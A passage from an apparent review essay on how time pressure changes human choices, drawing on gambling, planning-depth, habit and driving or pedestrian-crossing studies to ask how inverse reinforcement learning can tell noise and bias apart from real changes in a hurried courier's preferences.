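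This removes much of the conflict with the Basel experiments. The calm participants there had up to 30 seconds but could answer whenever they liked, and in the first experiment they took a median of 3.6 seconds. Their condition therefore resembles the unconstrained group in Austria, not the group that had to wait for 20 seconds. When the comparison is with people choosing at their own pace, both sets of results say that a deadline adds noise, and neither shows a clear change in preference. (The Austrian results on gains are less tidy. The unconstrained group gambled more than either of the others, and Kirchler and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive.)

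Results from a task in which one option was worse suggest that the 7-second limit was fairly mild. Participants could win by drawing a particular colour of jellybean from one of two bowls. The larger bowl looked more tempting but offered poorer odds. Under the deadline, 34% of people chose the larger bowl, compared with 28% with no constraint and 18% after the wait. Only the percentage after the wait differed significantly from the percentage with no constraint.

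The American experiment had no unconstrained group, so its shift could also be an effect of waiting. However, one Austrian experiment with students is weak evidence for that explanation in the general population of another country.

For a learner, a "calm" baseline could mean either choices made without time pressure or choices made after a forced delay. A courier who must study the map for 20 seconds before leaving the depot may be more careful about danger than one who picks a road without any rush. If so, the difference between hurried and studied trips combines the effect of hurry with the effect of enforced reflection. The gambling experiments can't settle which baseline better represents what the courier wants.

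### What else could explain the disagreement

Hurried participants took more risks in Basel, where every bonus was positive, but fewer risks over gains in Sweden and the US. In all of these cases, the share of risky choices moved towards 50%. People usually refused the riskier option in the Basel gambles, while they usually accepted the gambles in the Swedish and American questions. Researchers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about how hurry affects risk-taking just because they chose different gambles.

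This also limits what an average over the literature can show. The meta-analysis mentioned in the first section is useful evidence that the comparison condition matters. But unless the original studies separated noise from preference, averaging their changes in risk taking can't separate them either. If researchers happened to use mostly gambles that calm people usually turn down, noise alone would produce an average increase in risk taking.

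Deadline length may matter as well. The 2-second limit was close to the minimum time for reading two numbers, whereas 7 seconds was enough for nearly everyone to answer a question about one coin flip. According to Kirchler and colleagues, an earlier study by Kocher, Pahlke and Trautmann (2013) compared a 4-second limit with no limit, using more complicated gambles. Participants took less risk over losses under the limit, the opposite of the later result. The study had 176 people in one experiment and 95 in another, and its analysis did not separate noise from preference. If participants without a limit usually gambled on losses, extra noise under the limit could have produced the decrease.

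For anyone fitting these models, the most important difference between the studies is probably the number of choices per person. Olschewski and Rieskamp had 120 in each condition, enough to estimate a risk weight and a noise level for every participant. Kirchler and colleagues had only four or five, so they had to pool data across participants. Their much larger sample makes their averages more precise and covers a broader population, but it doesn't make up for having so few choices per person if the question is what changes within an individual.

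The difference that matters most for the courier is whether the choices involve gains or losses. The courier wants to avoid both time on the road and danger, so the problem looks more like a choice between losses than like the Basel gambles. The best evidence for stable preferences is about gains, while the evidence for a shift is strongest for losses. A person-by-person analysis of many choices between losses, with an unconstrained comparison, would be more informative about couriers than either study.

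### People who run out of time

A tight deadline also removes some of the data, because some people don't answer in time. Kocher, Schindler and colleagues (2018), in *Risk, Time Pressure, and Selection Effects*, tested whether the people who miss deadlines choose differently in the first place. They gave 379 participants in Munich two similar sets of 24 choices. In the hurried set, participants had 120 seconds for the first twelve choices and 80 seconds for the next twelve. In the calm set, they had 420 seconds for each group of twelve. Each limit covered all twelve choices, so a participant who lingered over one had less time for the rest. The experimenters would pay the worst possible outcome for any unanswered question.

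In the hurried set, 90 people ran out of time, compared with 3 in the calm set. Even in the calm set, those 90 took longer over the 24 choices than everyone else (324 seconds against 221), and their choices had a better average payoff.

The first twelve questions in each set offered a choice between a gamble with only losses and one with a chance of a gain but a worse average payoff. In the calm set, the 90 slower people chose the second gamble 47% of the time, and the rest chose it 61% of the time. The average for all 379 was 57%. If an analyst dropped the 90 from the hurried data but kept them in the calm data, the share of choices going to the second gamble would appear to rise from 57% to 61% even if nobody's behaviour had changed. This apparent rise is about as large as the whole rise in risky choices in each Basel experiment.

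Pressure changed these average shares only slightly. The share taking the chance of a gain went from 57.4% to 57.8%. On the other twelve questions, where one gamble had only gains and the other had a better average but a chance of a loss, the share avoiding the loss rose from 53.6% to 54.8%. Kocher and colleagues also fitted a model of risk preferences to each person's unhurried choices, and it predicted more than 65% of the hurried ones. Guessing would get 50%, so people's preferences carried over to some extent, but we cannot tell from this figure how many of the remaining errors came from noise and how many from changed preferences.

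In their review of 15 earlier experiments on risk and time pressure, they mark six as having potential selection problems and two as unclear. Six of the 15 had weak time pressure, for example because hardly anyone missed the limit. Only one, published by Busemeyer in 1985, clearly avoided both problems. It found more caution about gains and less about losses, as Kirchler and colleagues later did.

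Kocher and colleagues include the Kirchler study among those with potential selection problems, but missing answers are unlikely to explain the study's result that is hardest to reconcile with the noise account. On questions about losses, Americans gambled 63% of the time when hurried and 54% after a wait. The hurried group left 3.8% of these questions unanswered. Even if they would have taken the sure loss every time, the share gambling would fall only to about 60%, still well above 54%.

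Testing the same people in both conditions, as in Basel, keeps a difference between two groups of people from being mistaken for an effect of pressure, but it doesn't recover the choices they were too slow to make. If those were mostly close calls, the hurried data would contain too many easy decisions and understate the noise. A courier company's records could have both faults. If the company logs only parcels that arrived before noon, it omits trips by careful couriers who took the safe road and were late, and the remaining trips make hurried couriers as a group look more willing to accept danger than they are.

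## Errors that lean one way: shallower planning, habits and misjudged risk

Shallow planning, habit and misjudged danger can each make a hurried courier repeat the same mistake without any change in preferences. Lowering β brings the probability of choosing the worse of two options closer to 50% but never above it, so if the courier chooses the worse option more often than that, a learner that allows only for noise can fit the data only by changing the reward.

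### Looking fewer steps ahead

Suppose each of the courier's routes has two halves, and nearly all the danger on the fast route is at a junction in the second half.

| Route | First half | Second half | Whole route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5 minutes, hazard 0.5: −6 | 5 minutes, hazard 0.5: −6 | −12 |
| Fast | 3 minutes, hazard 0.5: −4 | 3 minutes, hazard 3.5: −10 | −14 |

The totals are the same as before. A courier who evaluates both halves prefers the safe route by 2. A courier who evaluates only the first half prefers the fast route by 2 and, at β = 1, takes it 88% of the time, even though β and the weights on minutes and hazard are unchanged.

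A learner that assumes full planning will misread these trips. If it gives each minute a weight of 1 and each unit of hazard a weight of h, the safe route's advantage is 3h − 4. At β = 1, an 88% share for the fast route implies h = 0.67, a third of the true weight. Adjusting β doesn't solve the problem, because at any positive β the fast route is the more likely choice only if h is below 1.33. Even if the courier looks only at the first half on just one hurried trip in five, the safe route's share falls from 88% to 73%, and the learner infers a weight of about 1.7.

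The direction of the error depends on the map. If the dangerous junction were in the first half, the same short-sighted courier would prefer the safe route by 4, and the learner would infer h = 2.67. Shallow planning favours whichever route has its drawbacks later, which may not be the fast one.

There is experimental evidence that deadlines make planning shallower. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, proposed that people value an action by adding two parts:

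(rewards simulated over the next k steps) + (habitual estimate of everything after that)

Here k is the planning depth, and at k = 0 the person acts purely from habit. The habitual estimate comes from past experience, so it does harm only when it is wrong. For example, a courier who learned the fast route before roadworks made the junction dangerous would judge the second half of the route from an out-of-date memory.

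In the experiment, 30 students in London made two successive choices between abstract pictures to reach one of four end states. Only one end state held a point at any time, and the point moved after about five trials. Each choice led to its usual destination 70% of the time and to a different one otherwise. Half the students had 2 seconds to respond at each stage, and the rest had 700 milliseconds.

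The unusual transitions made it possible to tell how far ahead people were planning. Suppose a student's first choice led to the usual middle state, the second led to an unusual end state, and the student found the point there. A student who plans both steps will switch first choices, because the other one is the better way back to that end state. A student who plans one step and then relies on habit will repeat the first choice, remembering only that the middle state turned out well.

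Students with 2 seconds showed more of the full-planning pattern, while those with 700 milliseconds showed more of the one-step pattern after rewarded trials, though not after unrewarded ones (p = 0.9). When Keramati and colleagues fitted mixtures of strategies to the choices, one-step planning had a significantly larger weight in the hurried group. At the second choice, where only one step remained, the weight on pure habit was 0.59 in the hurried group and 0.37 in the 2-second group.

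The students could only earn points and had nothing to trade against them, so a change in priorities is an unlikely explanation. However, the groups were small, and the hurried students did 500 trials while the others did 350, so some of their greater reliance on habit could have come from practice. *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* gives a theoretical reason to expect this. In its model, habitual estimates become more accurate with experience, so further planning becomes less worthwhile and search gradually becomes shallower. An experienced courier might therefore plan shallowly even when not in a hurry, with little effect on performance until the roads change.

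### A reward learner with several planning depths

In the London task, the experimenters knew the reward. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) instead tried to infer both a reward and a planning depth from behaviour. Their method, SC-AIRL, builds on adversarial IRL (AIRL), which alternates between training two competing programs. A policy generates behaviour, and a discriminator learns to distinguish it from recordings of people. The discriminator's scoring function is the policy's reward. In standard AIRL, the policy takes account of the whole future.

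SC-AIRL instead trains four policies, one for each planning depth, with a shared reward. The policy for depth h explicitly adds up rewards over the next h steps and uses its own learned estimate for later rewards, much like the model of Keramati and colleagues. At this stage, the discriminator compares people's behaviour with that of an equal mixture of the four policies.

Once training has finished, Kim and colleagues freeze the policies and fit a router, a small neural network that assigns a probability to each depth in each state. The predicted behaviour is then

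P(action in state s) = sum over depths h of P(h in state s) × P(action in state s at depth h)

They fit the router to make the recorded human actions as probable as possible, so it can select a shallow policy beside a busy road and a deep one on an empty pavement.

They tested the method on two simulated tasks. In the first, 52 people had 30 seconds to cross a road, with points for moving forward and finishing early, and penalties for collisions. The planning depths were 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps. In the second, 47 people overtook cars on a three-lane highway and earned points faster at higher speeds. The planning depths ranged from 2.4 to 4.8 seconds. The table shows how often each method's most probable action matched what people did in episodes held back from training.

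| Method | Pedestrian crossing | Highway overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AIRL | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One limited depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Several depths, with weights fixed within each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| SC-AIRL | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Plain imitation, with no reward | 68.9% | 79.4% |

On the crossing task, a single limited depth accounts for most of the improvement over standard AIRL. This fits Kim and colleagues' report that the Google Maps system predicted routes at least as well with a ten-step horizon as with an infinite one. Letting depth vary from state to state adds 3 to 4 percentage points over fixing the weights for an episode. Plain imitation is more accurate still because it trains directly on predicting the recorded actions, but it doesn't produce a reward that a robot could use on another task.

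These results are evidence that prediction improved, but they don't show that the learned reward is more accurate. Kim and colleagues fit the router after the reward is final, so the router cannot improve the reward. The rewards from SC-AIRL and standard AIRL also correlated at about 0.75 on the crossing task and 0.86 on the highway, not far from the correlations between repeated runs of the same method.

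More importantly for hurried people, SC-AIRL assumes, without testing, that shallow and deep planners share one reward. Suppose a researcher applied it to calm and hurried trips and let the router, but not the reward, depend on the level of pressure. If the courier really cared less about danger when hurried, the method could represent this only as a change in planning depth. It would then mistake a real preference for an error, which is the opposite of the noise-only learner's mistake.

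Nobody manipulated or directly measured planning depth in these tasks, so the fitted depth may not correspond to how far ahead people looked. Near other vehicles, the router shifted towards shallower policies on the crossing task but deeper ones on the highway. The highway shift was poorly reproducible across training runs (0.17 to 0.28). Participants with higher anxiety scores had less variable inferred depth on the crossing task (a correlation of −0.30), but the correlation was no longer significant after controlling for task score. Kim and colleagues suggest using time pressure to test whether their measure tracks real foresight.

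### Falling back on the usual route

Habit can act as the default policy in Ortega and Stocker's formula. In the earlier example, the default favours the fast route 80 to 20 while the safe route is better by 2, so the log-odds of taking the safe route are

2β + ln(0.2 / 0.8) = 2β − 1.39

The part that depends on the courier's wants shrinks as β falls, but the part that comes from habit stays the same and is the larger of the two below β = 0.69. The last column below shows the hazard weight that a learner would infer if it were given the correct β but its model left out the habit.

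| β | Share taking the safe route | Inferred hazard weight (true value 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 93% | 1.77 |
| 1 | 65% | 1.54 |
| 0.5 | 40% | 1.08 |

If β is 1 on calm trips and 0.5 on hurried ones, the learner's estimate of how much the courier cares about danger will be 30% lower for hurried trips, although the courier's preferences haven't changed. This happens because the habit looks like a bonus of 1.39/β for the fast route, which doubles when β halves. Using only calm data doesn't remove the bias. At the calm estimate of 1.54, a robot would not take the detour from the first section that costs 9 minutes and removes 5 units of hazard, though the courier would.

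A learner could instead assume one reward for both conditions and fit a separate β to each. With equal numbers of calm and hurried trips, it would correctly rank the safe route first and treat the hurried trips as random (β = 0). But if hurried trips outnumbered calm ones by more than about 2.5 to 1, it would rank the fast route first and treat the calm trips as random.

Practised responses can intrude when people have little time. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* describes an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues in which people learned to press one of four keys for each of four stimuli. One group practised for 4,000 trials over four days, and another for about 40 trials. The experimenters then swapped the correct keys for two of the stimuli. The heavily trained group pressed the old keys more often than the other group when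 they had to respond quickly, but not when they had more than 600 milliseconds.

Results like this may not hold for every habit. In *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) trained people for six days, then gave them one of two tests with 0.2 to 1.4 seconds to prepare each response. One test required people to replace an old response with a new one. The other required them to withhold a response whose outcome had lost its value. The two tests gave different results. For a hurried courier, taking a different turn and not setting off at all may therefore be different problems, even if both habits have had the same amount of practice.

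A habit can also vary in strength with the situation. In *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, Wagner, Frölich and colleagues (2026) had 60 people follow targets on a screen for two days, often in a hidden repeating sequence. Occasionally two targets appeared, one with an 80% chance of a point and the other with a 20% chance. People chose the better target more often when it was next in the sequence, and less often when the sequence led to the worse one. The models that fitted best added a term for past repetition to the difference in value, much as the formula above does. Data from half the participants gave substantial evidence that the influence of repetition also changed when habit and reward conflicted. A fixed 80 to 20 default cannot represent that change. Because every choice had a 600-millisecond deadline, the experiment cannot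 show the deadline's effect.

People take habit into account when they interpret one another's actions, but a learner that treats hurry only as noise does not. In *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, participants predicted more habitual actions from someone under time pressure or cognitive load, and they generally considered actions less blameworthy when they attributed them to habit.

### Defaults for safety, danger and familiar options

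Some defaults may exist before any practice. In *Investigating the origin and consequences of endogenous default options*, Couto, van Maanen and Lebreton (2020) asked 37 people to choose between gambles with gains and 36 others to choose between gambles with losses. Each pair had a safer gamble, with a likely but smaller gain or loss, and a riskier gamble, with a larger but less likely one. Cues asked participants to be as thoughtful as possible, as fast as possible, or both. In each experiment, the researchers designed one set of gambles so that people would choose the safer option about 70% of the time, and another so that they would choose it about 30% of the time.

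As time pressure rose, these two groups both shifted towards the safer option for gains and the riskier option for losses. Pure noise should have brought them closer to 50% from opposite sides. The estimated effect of going from the slowest instruction to the fastest would turn a 50% share of safe choices into 61% for gains or 36% for losses. If a courier treats minutes and danger as losses, this kind of bias would favour the riskier road.

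Couto and colleagues interpret the shift as a natural default, but a change in risk preference would produce the same pattern, and the directions match those that Kirchler and colleagues attributed to preference. The comparison is also complicated because participants could earn an extra euro if their response times differed between conditions as instructed. This gave them a reason to slow down when asked to be thoughtful, so the slow baseline is more like a forced wait than like choosing at one's own pace.

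Separately, over the 324 choices in the main session, people increasingly chose whichever type of gamble their set encouraged. Couto and colleagues found no sign that time pressure strengthened this learned default, although the habit formula predicts that it would. But noisier choices would pull both groups back towards 50%, which could hide a stronger influence of habit.

Hurried people may also stay with an option because they have just chosen it. In *Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to uncertainty*, Wu, Schulz and colleagues (2022) had 99 people play 40 rounds of a game with four options whose payoffs they had to learn by trying them. Players made 20 choices in each round, with either 400 milliseconds per choice or no time limit.

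With less time, people earned less and their choices were less sensitive to reward, as we would expect from extra noise. But their choices became less varied, whereas noise should make them more varied. People's odds of repeating their previous choice were 1.4 times as high, and the payoff from that choice had less influence on whether they repeated it. In rounds where all four options had the same average payoff, people with unlimited time were more likely to choose the option with the most variable payoffs, and time pressure reduced this tendency.

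Suppose a courier tries a new bypass on quiet days but keeps to yesterday's route when hurried. A learner that ignores exploration might infer a dislike of unfamiliar roads and add a permanent penalty for them. A robot using that reward would then avoid the bypass even with all night to try it. If yesterday's route was the safe one, the same habit would instead make the courier look more cautious. Repetition is not always a mistake, since evaluating an unfamiliar option takes time that a hurried person may not have.

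### Misjudging the danger

A rushed courier might plan the whole trip and ignore habit, but still misjudge the danger. The fast route has 3 more units of hazard than the safe one. If the courier estimates the difference at only 1.5, the extra hazard seems to lower the fast route's value by 3, while the shorter trip raises it by 4. The fast route then appears better by 1, and the probability of choosing the safe route falls to 27% at β = 1. A learner that uses the true hazards will infer a hazard weight of 1, half the real one, because it treats the courier's misjudgment as a weaker aversion to hazard.

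Misjudgement can also make people look too cautious. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, gave robots a model of people based on cumulative prospect theory, a model of risky choice from behavioural economics. The theory changes both the outcomes and the probabilities before it calculates the value of an option. A gain of x counts as xᵃ and a loss of x counts as −λxᵇ, where a and b lie between 0 and 1. A value of λ above 1 makes losses count for more than equal gains. For losses, the theory replaces a probability p with the weight

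w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ)

where δ also lies between 0 and 1. Gains have a similar formula with a separate exponent. If δ is 0.7, for example, a 5% chance has a weight of about 11% and a 95% chance has a weight of about 86%. With several possible outcomes, the theory applies the weights cumulatively, starting with the best gains and the worst losses. Kwon and colleagues then rescale the weights to add up to 1, multiply them by the transformed outcomes, and put the total into the usual Boltzmann formula. Their robot can therefore expect someone to favour an option with the lower average reward, which a Boltzmann model using the true averages never does.

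Suppose a driver approaching a yellow light has a 5% chance of a $500 ticket if they accelerate. The average cost is $25. A driver who weights that chance as 11%, but counts a $500 loss as $500, will act as if the average cost were $55. A reward-learning model built on accurate probabilities can fit this behavior only by making a $500 ticket as bad for the driver as a $1,100 loss. That inferred reward would make poor predictions on a road with a 50% chance of a ticket, because the distortion is different there.

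Kwon and colleagues put a similar choice to 30 people online. The participants imagined returning a rental car and chose whether to accelerate through a yellow light or stop. Running a red light would cost $500, while stopping would make them late and bring a different fine. The chance of the light turning red was either 5% or 95%. Participants either received no information about this chance, saw the exact figure, or saw a record of what had happened to earlier cars. They had either 8 seconds or unlimited time to answer.

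Most people stopped in every condition, even though accelerating had the better average outcome when the chance of a red light was 5%. The prospect-theory model predicted the share of people who stopped much better than the noise-only model at 5%, and about equally well at 95%. Its advantage at 5% was almost inevitable once most people had stopped, because only the prospect-theory model can predict that a majority will choose the option with the worse average outcome.

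The main comparison is between the two models, not between hurried and unhurried drivers. Everyone answered the timed questions first, so practice or a wish to be consistent could have affected the untimed answers. The eight-second limit was also slightly longer than the one that seemed fairly mild in the gambling experiments. The study is good evidence that a robot should allow for people's consistent departures from the choice with the best average outcome, but it provides little evidence about whether a deadline causes them.

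*Dissociable contributions of ventromedial prefrontal and posterior parietal cortex to value-guided choice* (2014) fitted a version of prospect theory to choices made under three timing conditions, with median response times of about 0.8, 1.2 and 3.4 seconds. The slowest condition included a compulsory 3-second wait. Choices were noisiest in the fastest condition, but the parameter for how people distort reward size also differed with timing. A model that changes only β, the choice-noise parameter, would therefore miss part of the effect, although the forced wait makes it hard to attribute the whole effect to hurry.

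Ferro and Sornette (2020), in *Stochastic representation decision theory*, also offer a theoretical account of how a deadline could distort judgements of risk. They represent deliberation as a particle wandering randomly along several branches, one for each possible outcome. More probable outcomes have shorter branches, and better outcomes pull the particle more strongly. When the particle first reaches the end of a branch, the person chooses the gamble that branch belongs to. If time is limited, the model predicts that some preferences between gambles will reverse and that the apparent weighting of probabilities will change shape. A person could then seem to have new priorities when only the time to deliberate had changed.

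Even without a deadline, calling a risky choice an error requires a judgement about what the person wants. In another task by Kwon and colleagues, people built cup towers with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points for certain. An unstable one earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time, for an average of 21 points. In the laboratory, people built the stable tower in 75% of trials. A robot that anticipated this choice got in their way less, and they finished sooner.

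That robot only needed to predict people's choices, so it didn't matter whether they had misjudged the odds or preferred a sure 20 points to an 80% chance of nothing. A robot that chooses on someone's behalf needs to know which. Giving a 5% chance a weight of 11% may be a mistake that the robot should correct, but a high λ may just reflect how much the person minds a loss.

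## When taking more risk to save time is a real preference

A hurried courier may judge the danger correctly, plan the whole trip and still be right to take the fast route. If a parcel is due at noon, the safe route could make it late, which isn't a concern on an ordinary day.

### Lateness as a feature of the reward

Suppose the customer refuses parcels after noon, and a refusal costs the courier 5. The usual penalties of 1 per minute and 2 per unit of hazard still apply:

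reward = −(minutes) − 2 × (hazard) − 5 × (1 if late, 0 if on time)

| Minutes until noon | Safe route (10 minutes) | Fast route (6 minutes) | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | −12 | −14 | Safe |
| 8 | −12 − 5 = −17 | −14 | Fast |
| 5 | −12 − 5 = −17 | −14 − 5 = −19 | Safe |

The best route changes twice, although every weight stays the same. With 8 minutes left, the fast route is better by 3, and at β = 1 the courier takes it 95% of the time. With 5 minutes left, the parcel will be late either way, so the courier no longer has a reason to accept the extra hazard.

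A learner whose only features are minutes and hazard cannot represent the cost of lateness. If all its data came from trips with 8 minutes left, it would infer a hazard weight of 0.33 at β = 1, a sixth of the true value. The effect of a milder deadline is harder to notice. If traffic makes the safe route late on one trip in five, the expected cost of lateness is 1, and the safe route's share falls from 88% to 73%, the same drop that halving β would cause for these two routes.

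Adding a lateness feature corrects the error, but the learner then needs to know the deadline for each trip. The state must include the time remaining, because the best action at the same fork differs between 11:48 and 11:52. The learner also needs the correct form of the penalty. If the customer accepts late parcels but each minute of lateness adds a further penalty of 1, the fast route still scores better with 5 minutes left, at −15 against −17. A learner that assumed a single fixed penalty would predict that the courier slows down at that point, and would have to explain the continued hurry some other way.

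### Choosing a rate of error

Hurry also causes mistakes in carrying out an action, even when the person has picked the right one. Fitts's law, named after the psychologist Paul Fitts, relates the time a movement takes to the accuracy it needs:

movement time = a + b × log₂(2D / W)

D is the distance to the target, W is the target's width, and a and b are constants for a given person and type of movement. In one common version, W is instead the width within which about 96% of attempts land.

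Suppose the courier reaches 32 centimetres to press a locker button 2 centimetres wide, and a and b are both 0.1 seconds. The reach takes 0.6 seconds, and the courier misses 4% of the time. If the courier does it in 0.5 seconds, the formula gives a width of 4 centimetres, so the spread of where the finger lands has doubled. Because the button is still 2 centimetres wide, the courier now misses about 30% of the time. The usual explanation is that faster movements need stronger commands to the muscles, and stronger commands add more random variation to the movement.

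The faster reach saves a tenth of a second per attempt and adds 26 misses per 100 attempts, so it is the better choice whenever a second is worth more than 2.6 misses. Each miss is an accident, but the courier chooses the approximate miss rate by choosing how fast to reach. As noon approaches and seconds become more valuable, the courier should therefore miss more often, even if their skill and the importance of a miss stay the same.

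To learn from such behaviour, a program should treat the speed as the courier's action and the miss as one of its possible results. If it treats the miss as the action, it will wrongly conclude that the courier chooses carelessly or doesn't much mind missing.

The same trade-off appears in driving. *The effects of time pressure on driver performance and physiological activity* (Rendon-Velez, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2016) cites an experiment in which people kept to their lane less accurately when driving as fast as possible. In another, drivers slowed down when they had to hold their position precisely and drove faster when the lane was wider.

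People who foresee their own errors should allow for them. In a Delft driving simulator study by Rendon-Velez and colleagues, the standard deviation of a car's position in its lane rose from 24 to 30 centimetres when drivers were in a hurry. If the position follows a bell curve, a driver who aims to stay 60 centimetres from the kerb will reach it 0.6% of the time when calm and 2.3% of the time when hurried. Aiming for 75 centimetres would bring the hurried figure back to 0.6%.

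This leads to the testable prediction that a driver who has knowingly chosen speed should leave a wider margin wherever doing so adds little time. Being in a hurry is no reason to accept a danger that saves no time. Drivers who are unaware of their growing scatter, or who have stopped caring about danger, don't have this reason to widen the margin.

### Drivers with a reason to arrive on time

Rendon-Velez and colleagues had 54 people drive a 7-kilometre urban route twice. The first time, they imagined taking a friend to the airport with plenty of time. The second time, they had to finish in 80% of their first time, or 7 minutes 20 seconds if that was longer, while a recorded passenger complained about being late. The average driving time fell from 548 to 463 seconds, and average speed rose from 44 to 53 kilometres per hour.

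The drivers knew they were taking more risk. Their ratings of how risky the drive felt rose from 23 to 53 out of 100, although they had fallen between the practice drive and the calm one. The drivers also looked out earlier when approaching intersections, which is sensible when going faster.

The evidence on safety margins is mixed. Hurried drivers moved 11 centimetres towards the centre of the road, which left more room at the kerb. But Rendon-Velez and colleagues describe driving further left behind another car as a strategy for finishing the task, so the shift may have had nothing to do with safety. The shortest time gap to the car in front fell from an average of 4.1 seconds to 1.0. Oncoming traffic made overtaking impossible in these stretches, so closing up could save only about 3 seconds behind each car. Such a small saving is hard to explain as a careful trade of safety for time,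 unless drivers were preparing to overtake as soon as they could.

This experiment changed the consequences of lateness only through a story, since nobody lost money by arriving late. It did not limit thinking time directly, but a faster driver has less time to think before each junction, so a task deadline can create a series of decision deadlines. Only an experiment that varies the consequences of lateness and thinking time independently could measure each effect.

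*The Use of a Driving Simulator to Determine How Time Pressures Impact Driver Aggressiveness* (Fitzpatrick, Knodler and Samuel, 2017) describes an experiment that divided 36 drivers into three groups of 12. The control group drove normally for a guaranteed $30. Drivers in the other two groups were told they would get $30 if they avoided crashes and tickets and finished within their group's time limit, which was 16 or 14 minutes, and $15 otherwise. About 85% of the control group would have met the 16-minute limit, and about 15% would have met the 14-minute one.

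| | Control | 16-minute target | 14-minute target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap accepted when turning across traffic | 8.5 seconds | 7.5 seconds | 6.7 seconds |
| Overtook a slow truck | 1 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 5 of 11 |
| Drove through a light that had turned yellow | 38% | 54% | 68% |

Only the 14-minute group differed significantly from the control group. One of its drivers dropped out partway, and with so few people the exact percentages don't mean much.

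The timing of the speeding supports the idea that these drivers were responding to the stakes. At the first speed check, the 14-minute group was not significantly faster than the control group. A message then showed drivers how much of the route they had covered and how much of their time they had used. After that, the 14-minute group was faster at every check. If merely feeling rushed had caused the speeding, the group should have been faster from the start.

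The yellow lights are useful because each one changed when the driver was four seconds away, whatever the car's speed. So faster drivers had as long to decide as slower ones, although they would have had to brake harder to stop. The experiment as a whole varied the penalty for lateness and affected thinking time only through the speeds drivers chose.

Even so, the payments make the experiment a poor guide to how much danger people would accept on a real road. A crash cost $15, the same as being late. A driver who was sure to be late without taking risks would lose no more money by crashing, so even a very dangerous gap was worth trying. Fitzpatrick and colleagues acknowledge that this probably exaggerated their results. A learner that treated the simulated crashes as real ones would greatly underestimate how much people value safety.

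Low stakes are a general problem in simulators. In *Task-Difficulty Homeostasis in Car Following Models*, 9 of 144 simulated drives ended in a crash. That is about 31,000 crashes per 100 million kilometres, compared with about 170 accidents leading to insurance claims over the same distance on Finnish roads. The experimenters had encouraged people to follow closely, which explains some of the difference but surely not all.

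Huang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A study on young male drivers’ performance and cognitive shifts*, tested 32 young men on a real 7.1-kilometre road with ten sets of traffic lights. The men drove normally on the first day. On the second, the five fastest would each win 500 yuan. The average time fell from 16.0 to 14.1 minutes, and almost all of the saving came on the stretches between lights. Drivers changed lanes an average of 10.2 times, up from 8.5, and sped up and slowed down more often.

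The drivers' heart rate and skin conductance hardly changed, so there was no sign that stress had caused the faster driving. Huang and colleagues suggest that the drivers were calmly pursuing a reward. The prize made speed more valuable without limiting thinking time. However, it wasn't a deadline, and missing a train may be more stressful than missing a prize. Everyone also drove the hurried trip second, so familiarity with the route could explain some of the time saved.

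### Hurrying across a road

Pedestrians can save time by walking faster as well as by accepting more danger. Tian, Markkula and colleagues (2022), in *Impacts of visual and cognitive distractions and time pressure on pedestrian crossing behaviour*, had 60 people physically cross a simulated one-lane road between cars travelling at 30 miles per hour. In one condition, participants saw a timer and had to cross as quickly as possible, but safely and without running. In another, they heard a series of numbers and, after each one, had to repeat the number before it.

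| Time to spare on reaching the other side | Ordinary crossing | Told to hurry | Memory task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (a possible collision) | 20.7% | 9.9% | 18.2% |
| Less than 1.5 seconds | 28.9% | 44.3% | 36.4% |
| More than 1.5 seconds | 50.4% | 45.8% | 45.4% |

Both hurry and the memory task made people accept smaller gaps between cars. But hurried people set off 0.18 seconds sooner and crossed 0.10 seconds faster, which gave them 0.28 seconds more time to spare in a gap of the same size. As a result, they had less than half as many possible collisions, although more of their crossings were tight. People doing the memory task set off only 0.07 seconds sooner and took 0.07 seconds longer to cross, so they gained no time to spare.

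We would expect the hurried pattern from people who want to save time and take some care over how they do it. The pattern also shows why a learner may need more features than hazard and minutes. Calm pedestrians accepted some danger that they could have avoided by walking faster, so a learner that leaves out effort could mistake a reluctance to walk fast for a lack of concern about cars.

But the instructions told people to stay safe, which could account for some of their compensation. Participants also lost nothing by being slow. Tian and colleagues used instructions to change the value of speed and a memory task to reduce people's capacity to think. They didn't set a time limit for the decision.

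In *Using a Virtual Environment to Study Pedestrian Behaviors* (Morrongiello, Corbett and colleagues, 2015), children and adults under time pressure looked at the traffic for less time before setting off, chose shorter gaps and let the car come closer. Because they spent less time looking, their choices could reflect either a greater willingness to take risks or poorer judgement. *Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making* (2024) attributes some apparent biases in crossing to rational adaptation to imperfect vision, so judgement that looks poor is not necessarily careless.

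### When only the time to think changes

*Time Pressure Affects the Risk Preference and Outcome Evaluation* (Lin and Jia, 2023) is motivated by delivery riders, whose crashes it connects with strict time limits set by platforms that can penalize late orders. The experiment, however, had no such penalty. Lin and Jia gave 38 students 1, 2 or 3 seconds to choose between a small bet and one five times as large, with equal chances of winning and losing. Students chose the larger bet more often when they had less time.

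This evidence is about a deadline for making a decision, so we can't infer from it how a rider with plenty of time to think would respond to a penalty for being late. It also doesn't establish that the students' preferences changed, because if they usually avoided the larger bet, more noise in their choices would also make them choose it more often.

Maule and colleagues (2000), in *Effects of time-pressure on decision-making under uncertainty*, varied the effort needed to be safe, which is closer to the courier's problem. Participants chose between a safe and a risky action in a series of scenarios, which Maule and Summers (2016), in *The effects of time pressure on managerial decision making*, describe as hypothetical everyday risks. The safe action took either a lot of effort or a little, and the outcomes were either positive or negative. Half the participants had a deadline for choosing,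 and the rest had unlimited time.

The deadline made people more anxious and more energetic. Its effect on risk taking depended on the scenario, especially on how much effort safety required. So it would be a mistake to give a learner one general adjustment for how hurry affects risk taking. A courier might respond to a deadline differently when safety requires a long detour than when it requires fastening a strap.

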